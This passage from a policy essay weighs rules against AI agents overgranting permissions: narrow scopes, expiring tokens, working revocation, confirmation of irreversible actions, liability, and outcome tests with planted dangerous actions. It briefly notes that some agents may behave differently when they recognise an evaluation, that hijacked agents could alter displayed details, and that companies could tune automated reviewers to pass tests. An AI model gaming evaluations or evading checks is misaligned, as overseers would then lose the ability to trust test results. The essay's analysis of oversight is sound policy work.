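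A platform gains very little when users grant a permission that no current feature uses. If ChatGPT's Gmail connector had started with only the access its features needed, OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to push users towards more. In contrast, the platform and the user both have a strong reason to change a default that makes the agent ask before each step, because both want fewer interruptions. Permission to send email is an intermediate case. Many users will eventually want it, and the platform benefits when the agent can finish more tasks, so a read-only default would need some protection against pressure to change it.

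The law can also reduce the platform's gain directly, as the fee cap did. For example, it could stop platforms from using the contents of connected mailboxes for advertising or model training. A platform would then have one less reason to seek access to the whole mailbox, although it would still benefit from extra usage.

### Possible rules for agents

Seven kinds of rule could address overgranting. Each has a version that a platform could follow on paper while changing almost nothing.

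| Rule | Explanation it mainly addresses | Complying in form only | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow starting scopes | Design | Request everything during the first task | More requests later |
| Access that expires | Design | Offer one button that renews everything | Reconnecting accounts; scheduled jobs that stop |
| Revocation that works | Design | Remove the account from the screen but keep the token | Almost none |
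| Separate confirmation of irreversible actions | Attention | Classify very few actions as irreversible | Delays, especially overnight |
| No steering towards "allow all" | Attention | Make the buttons equal but keep asking | A slower route to a setting that some people need |
| Published bypass and incident rates | Incentive | Choose flattering definitions | Some loss of privacy if researchers inspect logs |
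| Liability for harm | Incentive | Collect clicks as proof that the user accepted the risk | Higher prices or more restricted agents |

A rule requiring narrow starting scopes would have the receipts agent begin with read-only access and ask for more when a task required it. The rule has to apply to account providers as well as platforms, because a platform can't request a labels-only permission that Google doesn't offer. A platform could evade the rule with a form like the banks' two-box one. If the first task opens with a choice between "limited" and "full" access, no user starts with the narrow setting by default.

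Rules could require an agent's access to expire. A fixed 90-day limit would be tedious, since someone with eight connected accounts would have about 32 renewals a year and would probably soon approve them without reading. Ending access only after 90 days without use would affect few active users and remove many forgotten grants. The rule would have to define use as something the user requested, because otherwise a platform could prevent access from expiring by having its software check the user's mailbox once a month.

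A rule requiring platforms to make revocation work would ask the least of users and be fairly easy to test. An inspector could connect an account, revoke access and check whether the agent's next request fails. The GDPR already requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The Cowork sessions that kept access to folders and offered no way to revoke it would probably fall short of that standard. Revocation is harder when agents delegate work. Jenkins and colleagues warn that another agent may carry on as though consent still applied, and that other services may already have stored the data. A rule could require platforms to pass the revocation on to every agent that received access through them, but this wouldn't reliably recall copied files.

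A rule could require **separate confirmation of irreversible actions**. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, so a user whose agent took 400 actions a day would see about three prompts a day. The confirmation could appear in the account provider's own app, where a hijacked agent couldn't change the displayed recipient or amount. People still approve many bad actions, however clearly a screen describes them. The rule should therefore let companies skip the prompt if they make the action reversible, such as by holding an email for ten minutes or moving a message to the trash instead of deleting it. Users who would have approved the prompt by reflex could then undo the mistake if they noticed it in time.

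**No steering towards "allow all".** Equal buttons wouldn't have stopped the overdraft marketing, so a useful rule would also limit how often a platform can ask again after a refusal. Willis discusses stronger measures, such as making people keep the default for a time before they can opt out. US law did this for certain expensive mortgages, where borrowers had to pay taxes and insurance through the lender for a year before they could opt out. An equivalent rule for agents might make users wait a week before they could turn off all checks. This would annoy developers who run agents in disposable virtual machines, so the rule would need an exception for them. The US Constitution's protection of commercial speech also limits how far the government can control a company's sales pitch.

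Rules could require platforms to publish what share of sessions run without checks and how often agents cause serious harm. Buyers could then compare products, and insurers could price the risk. The rules would have to define terms such as "session" carefully, because a platform that counted every restart as a new session could halve its incident rate without preventing any incidents. A platform could also find fewer incidents by looking less hard, so an outside body would have to examine a random sample of sessions. The incident reports that the SAFE AI Act would require might supply some of this data, but calculating a rate would also require the company to publish how much people used the agent.

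**Liability for harm.** In the earlier example, an agent had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $500,000 loss, $450,000 of which fell on people other than the user. A platform liable for that share would expect to pay $2,250 per user per year, or $225 million for 100,000 users. Spending $1 million on narrower access that halved the risk would reduce its expected annual liability by $112.5 million. These figures are illustrative, but the investment would still pay for itself if the risk were 100 times smaller. Liability gives the platform a reason to find cheap protections that regulators have not thought of.

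Making platforms liable for losses could also lead them to show more prompts. If a user's approval shifts the loss back to her, every click gives the platform a legal defence, however tired or confused she was. Lawmakers could prevent this by making approval count only if the screen described the harmful consequence. Liability also works poorly against small developers who can't pay damages, unless the law requires insurance.

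None of these rules accounts for the view that broad access is often the right choice. If that is true for a particular job, a rule that delays or blocks access makes the user worse off. Exceptions for agents in a sandbox, or for work the user can undo, would cover many such jobs, but they would also give platforms a reason to claim that almost everything qualifies.

### The risk of fixing weak prompts in law

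If lawmakers in 2025 had copied the most careful coding agents and required a person to approve every shell command, the rule would have seemed sensible but could have kept Anthropic from adopting a better default. The company replaced manual approval by default with an automated reviewer, which caught far more of the dangerous commands in its test. Under the rule, platforms would have had little reason to look for such improvements, because asking for approval would have satisfied the law.

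Products also change faster than laws. Anthropic took about eight months to turn auto mode from a preview into the default for nearly everyone who uses Claude Code interactively. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the act's oversight duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. By then, "approve" buttons may matter less than rules for agents that supervise other agents.

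A regulator can also choose the wrong default. Willis points out that the overdraft evidence shows why people left the default but not whether leaving made them worse off. Some may have needed the money for an urgent payment. Regulators know even less about agents, since nobody has good estimates of how often broad access causes serious harm. Officials may also be slow to correct an overly cautious rule, because the work people never delegate is hard to see.

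These are good reasons not to legislate the design of permission screens. They apply less strongly to a rule that revoked tokens must stop working, because that will matter whatever the screen looks like.

### Requiring results instead of screens

A law could instead set the result a platform must achieve and let it choose the method. These examples use invented thresholds:

| Rule about the screen | Rule about the result |
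|---|---|
| Ask before every command | Stop at least 80% of planted dangerous actions and block under 1% of harmless ones |
| List permissions in plain language | At least 80% of new users can correctly state whether the agent can send email |
| Provide a "disconnect" button | The account provider refuses the agent's requests within one minute of revocation |
| Request only necessary scopes | After 90 days, most users' agents hold no permission that none of their tasks needed |

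On the same planted commands, manual approval by Anthropic's testers would fail the first of these rules and auto mode would pass. A company that later found a better method could adopt it without waiting for lawmakers. A platform could still ask users to approve each command if it showed that the approvals worked.

Some supporters of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three bills, want regulation to develop in this direction. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He favours competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. According to Hashim and colleagues, FRONTIER and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The White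 House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

If platforms choose and pay their own verifiers, competition between verifiers could weaken the tests, because a lenient verifier would attract more customers. A regulator could assign verifiers at random or remove those whose approved products later cause unusually many incidents. Removing verifiers would take longer to work, since serious incidents are rare and companies may not discover them quickly.

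The tests would also need many cases. Anthropic's sample of 52 real cases of overreach was too small to show whether auto mode met an 80% threshold. With 1,000 cases, the uncertainty would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. Verifiers would have to keep the cases secret and replace them often, or companies could tune their reviewers to pass.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that one-time certification isn't enough for agents, because a developer may update the model or connect new tools after the test, and some agents may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. They call for continuous auditing. For a permission system, this could mean repeating the planted tests after each major update and comparing the results with a sample of real sessions.

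A threshold can also become outdated. A requirement to stop 80% of dangerous actions might be demanding in 2026 but far too lenient two years later, when agents can reach more accounts and act for longer without supervision. The regulator would need the power to raise the figure without a new law, and a duty to publish the evidence behind each change so that companies and users could challenge it.
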